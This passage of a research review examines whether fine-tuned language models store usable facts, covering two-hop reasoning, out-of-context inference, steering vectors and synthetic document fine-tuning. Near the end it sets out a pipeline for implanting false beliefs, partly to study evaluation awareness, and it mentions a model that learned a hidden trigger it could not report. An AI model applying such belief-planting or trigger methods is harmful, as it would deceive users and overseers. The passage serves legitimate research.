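The procedure adds nothing from outside, since the replacement comes from the model's own processing of the same question. After fine-tuning on 1,000 biomedical facts, the six models gave these results:

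| Model | Single facts | Two-hop questions | Two-hop, after moving the representation | Two-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 39.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | Not reported |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | Not reported |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | Not reported |

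On academic facts, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 5–8 per cent to 18–31 per cent. Without any intervention, the models correctly answered 77–87 per cent of biomedical questions that asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. But the models had already been trained to give that protein as the answer for each drug separately, so recalling the association for one drug could be enough.

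Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers where the model's existing mechanisms for multi-step reasoning don't use them. The most useful representations came from early or late layers, and they helped when moved into the middle layers.

Dai and colleagues also tracked models during training. They fine-tuned each model only on the facts needed for one question, and some models eventually learned to answer it unaided. When those models had just memorised the facts, moving a representation already produced the right answer in 73 per cent of the LLaMA runs and 63 per cent of the Qwen runs, compared with 12 and 5 per cent without the change. This order of events supports the idea that a model can hold the information it needs before it can use it. In other runs the ability never appeared. They attribute this to the training objective, which produces almost no further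 change in the model once it predicts the single facts correctly.

### Was the fact stored but not routed?

Direct recall shows that the facts were in the weights, at least in the trained direction. The self-patching results add to this only if they show that the facts were nearly usable, and there are two reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

The researchers used the correct answers to choose which layers to patch. They counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and the best pair could differ between questions. This allows 1,296 attempts per question for a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen2.5-3B, but only 256 for the 16-layer LLaMA-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest score after patching and LLaMA-3.2-1B had the lowest, as one would expect if the number of attempts mattered, though the two models also differ in other ways.

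To check whether any disturbance would help, Dai and colleagues inserted representations from unrelated questions, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy only from 11.4 to 18.4 per cent. However, they inserted each one at the layer it came from, so this control had 36 attempts per question instead of 1,296. Comparing different words in the question gives more convincing evidence. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had failed, moving the entity's representation recovered 64 per cent, while moving that of a randomly chosen word recovered 14 per cent. If the search was equally wide in both cases, luck explains only a small part of the recovery.

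The other reason for doubt is that moving a representation can give the model extra computation. If the representation from layer 27 replaces the one at layer 18, the layers in between process it a second time, as if the network were deeper. Perhaps the model finds IGFBP3 only in its later layers and then has too few layers left to look up the drug, in which case the problem would be more about timing than about where the fact is stored. This cannot be the whole explanation, because moving early representations to the middle layers also helped, and that skips computation. Dai and colleagues found this result surprising, and it remains unclear why it works.

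Balesni and colleagues had tested the importance of layer order more directly. They trained Llama on the marriages by changing only the first 12 or so of its 32 layers, and on the birthplaces by changing only the next 12 or so. The spouse's name should then be available before the model looks up the birthplace. Accuracy had been at chance in the original experiment, and forcing the right order did not improve it. If order were the only problem, about half of the facts should have been in the right order by luck in the original experiment, and accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. They also trained the model to represent the spouse's name in a middle layer when processing two-hop questions. It learned to do so for the couples in the training data but not for new ones.

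These failures count against any explanation that says the facts are merely stored in the wrong layers. They are not decisive, because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts. The layer experiments with invented countries also showed that restricting which layers can change doesn't fully determine what those layers learn.

The fairest test of Dai and colleagues' explanation is a training method they derived from it, since the method doesn't depend on knowing the answers to individual questions. While fine-tuning on single facts, they penalized any difference between the entity's representations halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. They chose these layers in a pilot on one model and used the same relative depths for the other three. They trained on no two-hop questions and tested the models without patching.

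| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The improvement was consistent across repeated runs, and it disappeared when the researchers applied the penalty to the words just before the entity. So the layer at which information becomes available seems to matter. But the gains were 2 to 9 percentage points, whereas choosing the best layers for each question had gained the same models 21 to 43. Part of the difference is probably because this method is a crude way to bring stored facts into use, and part because the larger figure includes gains from searching for the right answer and from extra computation.

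### What written reasoning recovers

Writing out the steps lets a model use stored facts without any change to its internals. In Dai and colleagues' table, this helped the largest Qwen model far more than the smallest. They emphasise that written reasoning did worse than self-patching, but written reasoning was limited to one attempt per question, without access to the answer. They also counted a response as wrong if it lacked the label "Answer:", and they had fine-tuned the models for 50 passes on answers without reasoning. On the questions about what two facts have in common, asking for written steps cut accuracy from nearly 80 per cent to between 24 and 40 per cent, so the format was probably causing errors. Balesni and colleagues' models did much better with written steps after being trained on them.

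A model that writes out the intermediate steps is reasoning in context, by Evans's definition. Its success shows that it can retrieve each fact when given a suitable cue, but does not show that it can use the facts together wherever they are needed.

Reversed facts are harder because the model may have no suitable cue to start from. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that chain of thought can help a model work with information it has already retrieved, but does not guarantee that a reversed question will retrieve it. A model with only the forward link, from director to film, could still propose directors and check each one, but a question about "A Journey Through Time" provides little to prompt it to propose Barrington.

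Reasoning can help models recall many facts that they stored during pretraining but cannot recall directly. Calderon and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact only if it could answer two direct and two reversed questions about it. Without reasoning, the leading models failed this test for 25 to 33 per cent of the facts. Across the models tested, reasoning first recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had stored but could not otherwise recall. The gains were largest for rare facts and reversed questions.

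Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked why reasoning helps with simple factual questions, which have no steps to work through. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so the weights were the same either way. With up to 100 attempts at each question, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that some models answered correctly at least once. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain seemed to come mostly from better recall.

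Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less. But the benefit had a limit, and on the first set accuracy fell when the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens. If meaningless text can help a model retrieve a stored fact, extra processing might also account for some of the success of self-patching.

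Most of the gain depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning, which often listed facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of full reasoning, so the facts in effect served as better cues. However, a final answer was more likely to be wrong when the model had invented some of the related facts.

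This mechanism may not work as well for facts learned in fine-tuning. A model trying to recall Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son can write down what it knows about actors, their families and their films, and any of this might lead to Tom Cruise. It knows nothing about Daphne Barrington beyond one description, so it has no related facts to lead it to her name. Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. tested only facts from pretraining, where a weak reverse link may already exist for reasoning to strengthen. Their results show that a model can fail to recall something it has stored, but not that reasoning can supply a link that training in one direction never created.

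## Do out-of-context successes show knowledge or learned association?

Fine-tuned models sometimes reach correct conclusions that no training text stated, and do so without writing out any reasoning. These successes are the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can produce declarative knowledge. But researchers have proposed simple mechanisms that would produce the same conclusions, and one of these would also produce false ones.

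### Inferring a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on documents that each gave a little evidence about a fact but never stated it. In one task, the fact was that "City 50337" stands for Paris. A typical document contained a question about the distance between City 50337 and Santiago, along with the answer, 11,800 kilometres.

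The researchers replaced the names of five famous cities with codenames and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents for each. The documents gave distances or compass directions between the codenamed city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised in pretraining.

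The test questions took forms that were absent from the training data. GPT-3.5 correctly named the city behind a codename 56 per cent of the time, not counting refusals, compared with 20 per cent for picking one of the five hidden cities at random. The researchers also asked which of five foods was common in the city, with the four wrong options taken from neighbouring countries. The model gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent, although it first had to infer which country the city was in.

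The prompts in both training and testing included the hint that a GPS company had given code numbers to real cities, so the model only had to work out which city each code stood for. The models were also worse at estimating distances from the hidden city to places less than 2,000 kilometres away. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those in the training data. If so, a tendency learned in training limited how the models could use a fact they could otherwise state.

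### Functions and coins

In another task, the models were trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. GPT-3.5 correctly defined x − 1 about 65 per cent of the time. It showed no ability to define x + 5, and often answered x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run, models could define functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which should be rarer in pretraining data.

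The models could also work out a function's input from its output, although they had been trained only in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because a model that has identified a simple function can invert it using what it learned in pretraining. The question also contains the function's name, which is the model's usual cue. Combining functions was harder. The models beat the baseline by only 6 per cent when they applied one function to the output of another, and by 20 per cent when they added or subtracted two functions' outputs, even though their training had included these operations on other functions.

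In a third task, models trained on single coin flips had to judge whether the coin favoured one side 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Making this judgement with 90 per cent accuracy takes at least 122 flips. Every model preferred the answer 80 per cent, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The weights therefore held information about the coin that the models' answers barely revealed.

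A model might call any unknown city Paris just because Paris is famous. For most open questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used as a baseline how likely the model was to give the same answer when the prompt contained a different codename. For the multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines in all five tasks, though not on every kind of question, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks on which both were tested.

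### When does the inference happen?

The models might have memorised the distances and worked out the city from them when asked. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned on them. It did no better than the baseline on cities, coins or a task about hidden true-or-false values. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 hardly helped, so it probably did not fail for lack of evidence.

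If the model can't infer the city from documents in its prompt, it probably doesn't infer it from memorised ones either. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models learn the hidden fact during fine-tuning. Evans similarly suggests that some of the reasoning in these cases may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data.

This is the opposite of the result for the invented celebrities, where models did far better with the facts in the prompt. Learning the hidden city's identity helps the model predict thousands of training answers, much as learning the rules helped with Ghosh and colleagues' artificial grammars.

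### Learning a procedure from its code

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model could carry out a procedure after training only on its description. They generated short Python programs that turn one whole number into another through loops, conditions and arithmetic, and gave each a name. Their main method had two stages:

1. Train the model on 100 programs, using both their code and 30 worked examples of each.
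2. Train it on the code of 100 other programs, with no examples of running them.

They then gave the model a word problem containing the name of a program from the second stage and an input, and asked for the output. Before training, every model scored zero, because the programs were newly invented. After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37 per cent of the time. Training on either stage alone produced little or no ability, so the model needed both the code and practice with other programs.

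Models also succeeded when the stages came in a different order. They first trained on the code of all the programs, then practised running half of them, and learned to run the other half too. The later practice made it possible for them to use code already stored in their weights. Reinforcement learning achieved this faster than training on worked examples, which the models tended to memorise at first.

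Once the model had completed the first stage, training on a program's code was as useful as training on up to 100 worked examples of running it. The models could also produce some outputs without writing out intermediate steps, though less accurately. These immediate answers are better evidence than answers with written steps that a model can use the procedure internally.

Cook and colleagues found the same ability outside programming. They trained models on the rules of 100 invented grammars, with example sentences, and then on only the rules of 100 more. The models could then write sentences that obeyed many of the new grammars without writing out any reasoning. Models trained on just one of the two stages did about as well as a program that strung words together at random.

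These models had already been trained on the same kind of word problem with other programs, so the test format was not new to them. In a stricter test, GPT-4o was trained on 500 ordinary programming problems and then on the code of three new ciphers. It could apply the ciphers across a range of settings, including ones rare in a comparison set of worked examples. However, the ciphers were variations on well-known ones, so pretraining may have helped.

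Models learned a program better from code than from an equivalent description in English, especially the smaller models, and Cook and colleagues found it essential to vary the prompts that introduced the code. Models also ran programs less reliably after this training than when the code was in the prompt. They therefore did not meet the working definition of declarative knowledge, although memorised strings could not explain what they did.

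### Linking attributes that have nothing to do with each other

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mechanism behind valid out-of-context inferences also produces false ones. A model trained on "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris" may infer that Raul speaks French, which is sensible. But if the second sentence is "Alice codes in Java", the model may infer that Raul codes in Java.

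The researchers tested this with 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared one attribute, such as a birthplace. The training data included that attribute for all 20 people, but included another, such as the programming language they used, for only four. The researchers then tested the models on this second attribute for the other 16.

The scores below give the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model gave it the highest probability. Ordering the ten at random would give 4.5. A model that had learned only what kind of answer to give, such as a language, would rank the five candidates of that kind first, in random order, and average 2.0.

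| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

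In the four columns with arbitrary pairings, 17 of the 20 scores are better than 2.0, so the models usually did learn to link the attributes. They learned the arbitrary links less readily than the real one, and a few scores are close to chance. For each model and pairing, Huang and colleagues reported the best of several learning rates, chosen by test score, which would make the weaker results look better. They found the same tendency when they gave 500 real people randomly paired birthplaces and sports, although Llama's score in that test varied enormously between runs.

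"Hallucination" is a slightly misleading word for these answers. In the training data, all four Brazilians with a known programming language used the same one, and people from each of the other four countries also shared a language. If the researchers had assigned each person one of five languages at random, four people from one country would all share a language only once in 125 times. So it is reasonable to infer, at least within this invented world, that the next Brazilian uses the same language too. A person would probably hesitate because they know that birthplace doesn't determine programming language, but the models' answers showed little such hesitation.

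The wrong-language column suggests that prior knowledge still affects what a model infers. In that condition, the training data paired Tokyo with Marathi, for example. If only the regularity of the pairing mattered, the models should have learned such pairs as easily as Tokyo and Japanese, but all five did worse. Huang and colleagues accept that a link is probably easier to learn when it agrees with pretrained knowledge. Prior knowledge may therefore help models reach the valid conclusions but not the arbitrary ones, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that one mechanism explains both.

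*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides further evidence that misleading regularities can interfere with factual recall. In models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, stronger spurious correlations in the training data made the models worse at recalling facts about people in that data and less likely to decline questions about people who weren't in it.

### Why two matrices make the link

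Huang and colleagues explain the shared mechanism with a one-layer transformer. Attention carries information from earlier tokens through a value matrix and then an output matrix. Theorists often replace the two with their product, a single matrix, because it can represent the same functions. But gradient descent finds different solutions when it trains the two matrices separately than when it trains the single matrix.

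Take two countries, Brazil and Japan, which the training data pairs with the programming languages Assembly and Python. Ana was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly. Raul was also born in Brazil, but the data doesn't mention how Raul codes. Two people from Japan mirror them. As in Ma and colleagues' model of reversal, two entries add up to an answer's score, and each right answer needs a fixed lead. The smallest solution for this example, doubled to remove fractions, is:

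| Possible answer | Ana | Raul, with one matrix | Raul, with two matrices | "was born in" | "codes in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Japan | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Assembly | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Python | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For "Raul codes in", the single matrix gives Assembly and Python the same score, 0 + 1 = 1. With two matrices, Assembly scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Python scores −1 + 1 = 0. Raul's column has become a copy of Ana's, although the training sentences included nothing about Raul's coding.

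The difference comes from which solution gradient descent favours. With one matrix, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squared entries, so an entry stays at zero unless the training data requires a nonzero value. With two matrices, as in Ma and colleagues' model, it favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is lower when columns repeat the same pattern. For the four people's columns, copying the pattern raises the sum of squares from 12 to 16 but lowers the nuclear norm from about 4.5 to 4.

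Nothing in this calculation depends on whether birthplace and programming language have any real connection. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the inferred answer's lead is at least this share of the lead required for trained answers:

min(√(people with both facts ÷ people with only one), 1)

With 4 people and 16, as in the experiment on language models, this is √(4/16), or one half. Even one person per group with both facts produces some lead. The proof covers a one-layer model with a fixed attention pattern and no prior knowledge, so it shows how such links can arise but not how much they contribute in a large model.

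The theory's formula also gives zero if nobody in the training data has both facts. No document in *Connecting the Dots* paired a codename with the name of its city or a local food, so this mechanism cannot explain how the models connected them. It doesn't easily explain the Python programs either. The models practised with both code and outputs, but each new program has different code, so they could not learn its outputs by associating that code with a familiar answer.

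### A single vector added to the activations

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose a mechanism that does fit the hidden cities. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on some of the same tasks and on choices between safe and risky options. Evans describes an example of such risk training, in which a model trained to take financial risks calls itself "risk-loving", although its training data never mentioned risk.

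Wang and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights in one layer. They then compared that layer's output with and without the added weights at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The differences nearly always lay along the same line, so the added weights were in effect adding a single vector to the activations, even on text unrelated to the task.

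They then removed the added weights and inserted the vector by itself. This reproduced some of the out-of-context ability, though less reliably. A vector they trained directly, with the rest of the model frozen, matched or outperformed the added weights on the cities, functions and risk choices. For cities and functions, they inserted this vector only where the codename appeared.

They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of, for example, Tokyo, which it uses to answer questions about food, language and distance. Training on distances finds a vector that makes "City 12345" work like "Tokyo" in these computations. The model can then answer many new kinds of question about City 12345 because it could already answer them about Tokyo.

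This account fits some of the errors in the earlier experiments. When Treutlein and colleagues used Ankara as a hidden city, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Yet it could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The model seems to have given a familiar city near the right location, as we would expect if training mainly steers it towards representations it already has. Because of this problem, the researchers used only large, well-known cities in their main experiment.

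The evidence from inside the model is less clear. The vector for safe choices made words such as "cautious" and "lowering" more likely, which fits the hypothesis, but the vector for Tokyo made fragments with no apparent meaning more likely. An obvious way to build such a vector is to subtract the codename's activations from the real name's. This worked in early layers, but the trained vectors were very different from the result, and they also varied between training runs. Several vectors can apparently have the same effect, so "pointing to Tokyo" describes their effect better than their direction.

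These results also do not establish that ordinary fine-tuning works this way. When Wang and colleagues trained added weights in every layer, Gemma learned the training task but showed almost no out-of-context ability on cities or functions. They suggest that adding weights to only one layer avoided overfitting. GPT-3.5 succeeded under OpenAI's own fine-tuning method, but outsiders could not inspect how that method changed the model internally.

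In another task, a model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in its prompt, and later report that it had such a trigger. One constant vector was enough to produce the conditional behaviour, perhaps because it changed how the model attended to the trigger. But neither the vector nor the added weights enabled the model to report the trigger, which suggests that a model can learn to act on a condition without being able to state it.

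### How much can one vector hold?

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added invented symbols to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the vectors for those symbols, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained on yes/no questions about whether one symbol was smaller than, equal to or contained in another. For example, a model might learn that a < b and b < c, and then have to answer whether a < c.

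With only the minimum information needed to derive the answers, both models averaged 45 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With more varied examples, including ones where the answer was "no", Llama reached 65 per cent and Mistral 60 per cent. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the published version of the study, describes the models as mostly better than chance but not reasoning consistently.

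The models did better when the two symbols were further apart in the order. If they had been chaining one comparison to the next, distant pairs should have been harder, because they require longer chains. The models more likely gave each symbol an approximate position on a scale, much as they represent numbers, which made distant symbols easier to tell apart. A model can evidently use a vector to reach new conclusions without carrying out the corresponding logical steps.

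### Does a simple mechanism rule out knowledge?

A success can have a simple explanation and still show knowledge. Any fact in the weights must have some physical form, and the working definition of declarative knowledge concerns what the model can do with the fact. If one vector lets a model name the hidden city, its country and its food in unfamiliar kinds of question, the vector may be how the model stores the fact that the codename stands for that city.

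A model could use this mechanism to store a fact that attaches a new name to something it already knows well, such as "City 50337 is Paris". "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" connects two things the model has never encountered, so it has no existing representation of the film and its director to steer towards. Success with hidden cities is therefore weak evidence that a model can use an entirely new fact.

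The stored fact may also work in only one direction. A vector inserted at the codename has no effect on a question that leaves the codename out, such as "What is the code for Paris?" Treutlein and colleagues asked reversed questions about the cities but listed the codenames as options, so the model could start from the codenames, as it could from the celebrities' names.

The risk results are weaker evidence of knowledge. If a vector makes everything related to risk more likely, it will affect both the model's choices and the words it uses to describe itself. The model might then call itself "risk-loving" because of the vector, not because it has learned something about itself. One test would be to ask the fine-tuned model to describe a cautious stranger. If it also called the stranger risk-loving, its self-description would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

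A vector that points to an existing concept is a less plausible explanation when the model runs an invented program, because the program is new. Wang and colleagues tested only simple functions, and a long program can't be represented by choosing among familiar ones. But the training data for the new programs gave a name or problem first and then the code, and the test also started with the name or problem. A one-way association, combined with a general skill at running remembered code, could therefore produce the success. This goes beyond associating words, because the model has to do something with the code that no training text demonstrated for that program, but it is still less than knowledge the model could use from any starting point. A reverse test would show the model some inputs and outputs and ask which program produced them, much like the chatbot test in which GPT-4o had to name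 itself from its own replies.

### Controls that separate the readings

Four controls help to distinguish a usable fact from a learned association, and each of the main studies used only some of them.

| Control | Hidden cities and functions | Invented programs | Paired attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated attributes | Not the aim of the tests | Not the aim of the tests | Yes, in four of the five pairings |
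| Baseline without the training facts | Yes, with other codenames or the untrained model | Yes, including a model that had only practised on other programs | Comparison with chance is possible |
| Test format absent from training | Yes, except when combining functions | No, the model practised it on other programs | No, the model saw the same sentences about other people |
| Facts that prior knowledge cannot supply | Partly: the codename is new, but the city is not | Yes | Yes for the arbitrary pairings |

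Testing a model on an unrelated attribute shows whether it connects two things merely because they were correlated in training. This control would be stronger if the training data also gave a reason not to connect them, for instance by stating that a lottery decided which programming language each person used. A model that treated this statement as knowledge should then stop predicting Raul's programming language from his birthplace, while a model with only a learned association would probably continue.

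The baseline needs to match the test in everything except the fact in question. An untrained model often refuses to answer questions about an unknown codename, so asking the trained model about other codenames gives a better baseline. For the programs, the best baseline is the model that had been trained to run code but not yet trained on the test programs.

New test formats guard against a different mistake, which is to attribute an ability to training on the fact when the model learned it from other examples. Practice on other examples is still legitimate, because a model may need to learn how to use stored code before it can use any particular program, just as the biography models had to learn how to store facts. But the experimenter then needs to test a use that the practice didn't cover.

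Using facts that the model could not have learned in pretraining is the hardest control to combine with the others, because models generalise best when they can draw on what they already know. Cook and colleagues' programs come closest to combining them all. An experimenter could train a model on the code of a new program, then ask whether its output can ever be negative, or which of two programs gives the larger output for a certain input, without training the model on either kind of question. The baseline would be the same model with the code in its prompt.

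## How far does training on thousands of varied documents go?

Most of the training sets described so far contained one or a few kinds of text about each fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses thousands of generated documents of many kinds, all written as though a chosen claim were true. Researchers mostly use it to give models false beliefs, for example to study how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. In these studies, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

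### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific ideas for each type and write the documents.
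3. Have a model criticise and revise each document, so that it supports the claim clearly and agrees with the description.
4. Mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tune a model on them by next-token prediction.
5. Test the model with questions and tasks in which the claim matters.

One of their claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They typically generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per claim. Other pipelines are similar in scale. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The generator writes one to ten documents for each idea.

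Paraphrases of "Cakes bake at 450 °F" restate the temperature. A set of documents can also include a recipe that applies it, an oven manual that mentions 450 °F before cakes, and a safety guide that explains what the extra heat means for staff. The training text may therefore contain the reversed links and inferences that models in earlier experiments failed to produce on their own.

### Which claims took hold?

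Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. To test how generally the model applied each claim, they gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, asked about consequences of the claim without mentioning it, and asked for rough estimates that depended on it indirectly. For the cake claim, one estimate was a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

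The results depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Behaviour when challenged | Could a strict probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept the claim | No, for every claim tested |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept the claim | Not for three of the five |
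| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept the claim | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave up the claim | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

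Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues had a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and instructed it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position in at most 10 per cent of cases. Its reasoning about cakes covered both temperatures and included the fact that 350 °F was common advice, but its answer was still 450 °F.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same when a claim was only in the model's prompt, and models prompted this way often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe's result is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

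The strict probe in the table was harder to pass. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 subjects it had not been trained on. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The model may not disbelieve an implanted claim that this probe classifies as false, because the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe picked up traces of that style.

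The fine-tuned model applied most of the claims in tasks and indirect reasoning, as did the original model with the claim in its prompt. The fine-tuned model maintained the claims more consistently when challenged. This result comes closer to the working definition of declarative knowledge than most earlier results, in which models used facts much better when they were in the prompt than when they were stored only in the weights.

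But most of these claims concern subjects the model has already learned a lot about. It has learned how baking temperature relates to recipes, ovens and burns, so training may only need to replace 350 with 450 within those existing links. It has no such links for Daphne Barrington and her film. Events after the training data ends are newer to the model, but the original model already tended to favour the false versions because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. Good scores on those claims are therefore weaker evidence of what training added.

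### More text, or more kinds of text?

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether variety mattered when the number of texts was fixed at 40,000. They changed how many distinct prompts were used to generate the texts. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the description of the imagined world. Using more prompts made little difference to answers to direct questions about the claim, but considerably improved performance on tasks and indirect reasoning.

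The description already included some consequences of the claim, so its paraphrases were richer than paraphrases of one sentence. The model still applied the claim less well after training on them. Models usually began to favour a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. But for one obvious falsehood, cutting the number of different documents to 2,000 while training for the same number of steps lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent.

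*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar advantage for variety with true information. The goal was to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. The method, EntiGraph, prompts GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in each text, then gives it the text and two or three of those items and prompts it to explain how they are related. Repeating this for many combinations produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals.

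They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and let it write out its reasoning:

| Model and source of information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no access to the texts | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, relevant passages retrieved into its prompt | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, with both the training and the passages | 62.6% |

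Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse. With EntiGraph, each tenfold increase in the amount of text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly. Yang and colleagues stopped generating them at 38 million tokens, when EntiGraph was clearly ahead with the same amount of text.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents EntiGraph alongside a method that generates a large new corpus from the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that rewriting documents in new genres helped with inference questions, while paraphrasing hardly helped.

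### Could memorisation produce the same growth?

Yang and colleagues explain the growth with a mathematical model in which the language model doesn't generalise at all. They represent the language model's knowledge as a table with a 1 for every relation it has been trained on and a 0 for every other. Each relation runs one way, so the entry from A to B doesn't determine the entry from B to A.

Suppose the source texts link A to B and B to C, but never A to C. Training on the sources fills in only the first two entries. EntiGraph's generator can read both links, infer the third and write a document about it, and training on that document fills in the entry from A to C. The generator has then done the reasoning, and the trained model only has to memorise the result. (Training on inferences that a model wrote from its own prompt works in much the same way.)

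If each new document has a probability *a* of covering a particular relation, the probability that *t* documents have covered it is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵗ

A relation that appears in one document out of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of being covered after 100 documents. For a relation that appears in one out of 10,000, the chance is 1 per cent after 100 documents and 63 per cent after 10,000. Across many relations with different probabilities, the number covered grows quickly at first, then more slowly for a long period in a roughly logarithmic way, and levels off once the documents have covered everything the generator can infer.

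This curve closely fits the measured accuracy. Steady improvement with more synthetic text is therefore not evidence of flexible knowledge, because a model that never drew an inference could improve just as steadily if another model drew the inferences for it. The fit doesn't prove that Llama only memorised relations, since the formula is flexible enough to fit many smooth curves and a model that generalised might improve in a similar way.

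### What if the documents say that the claim is false?

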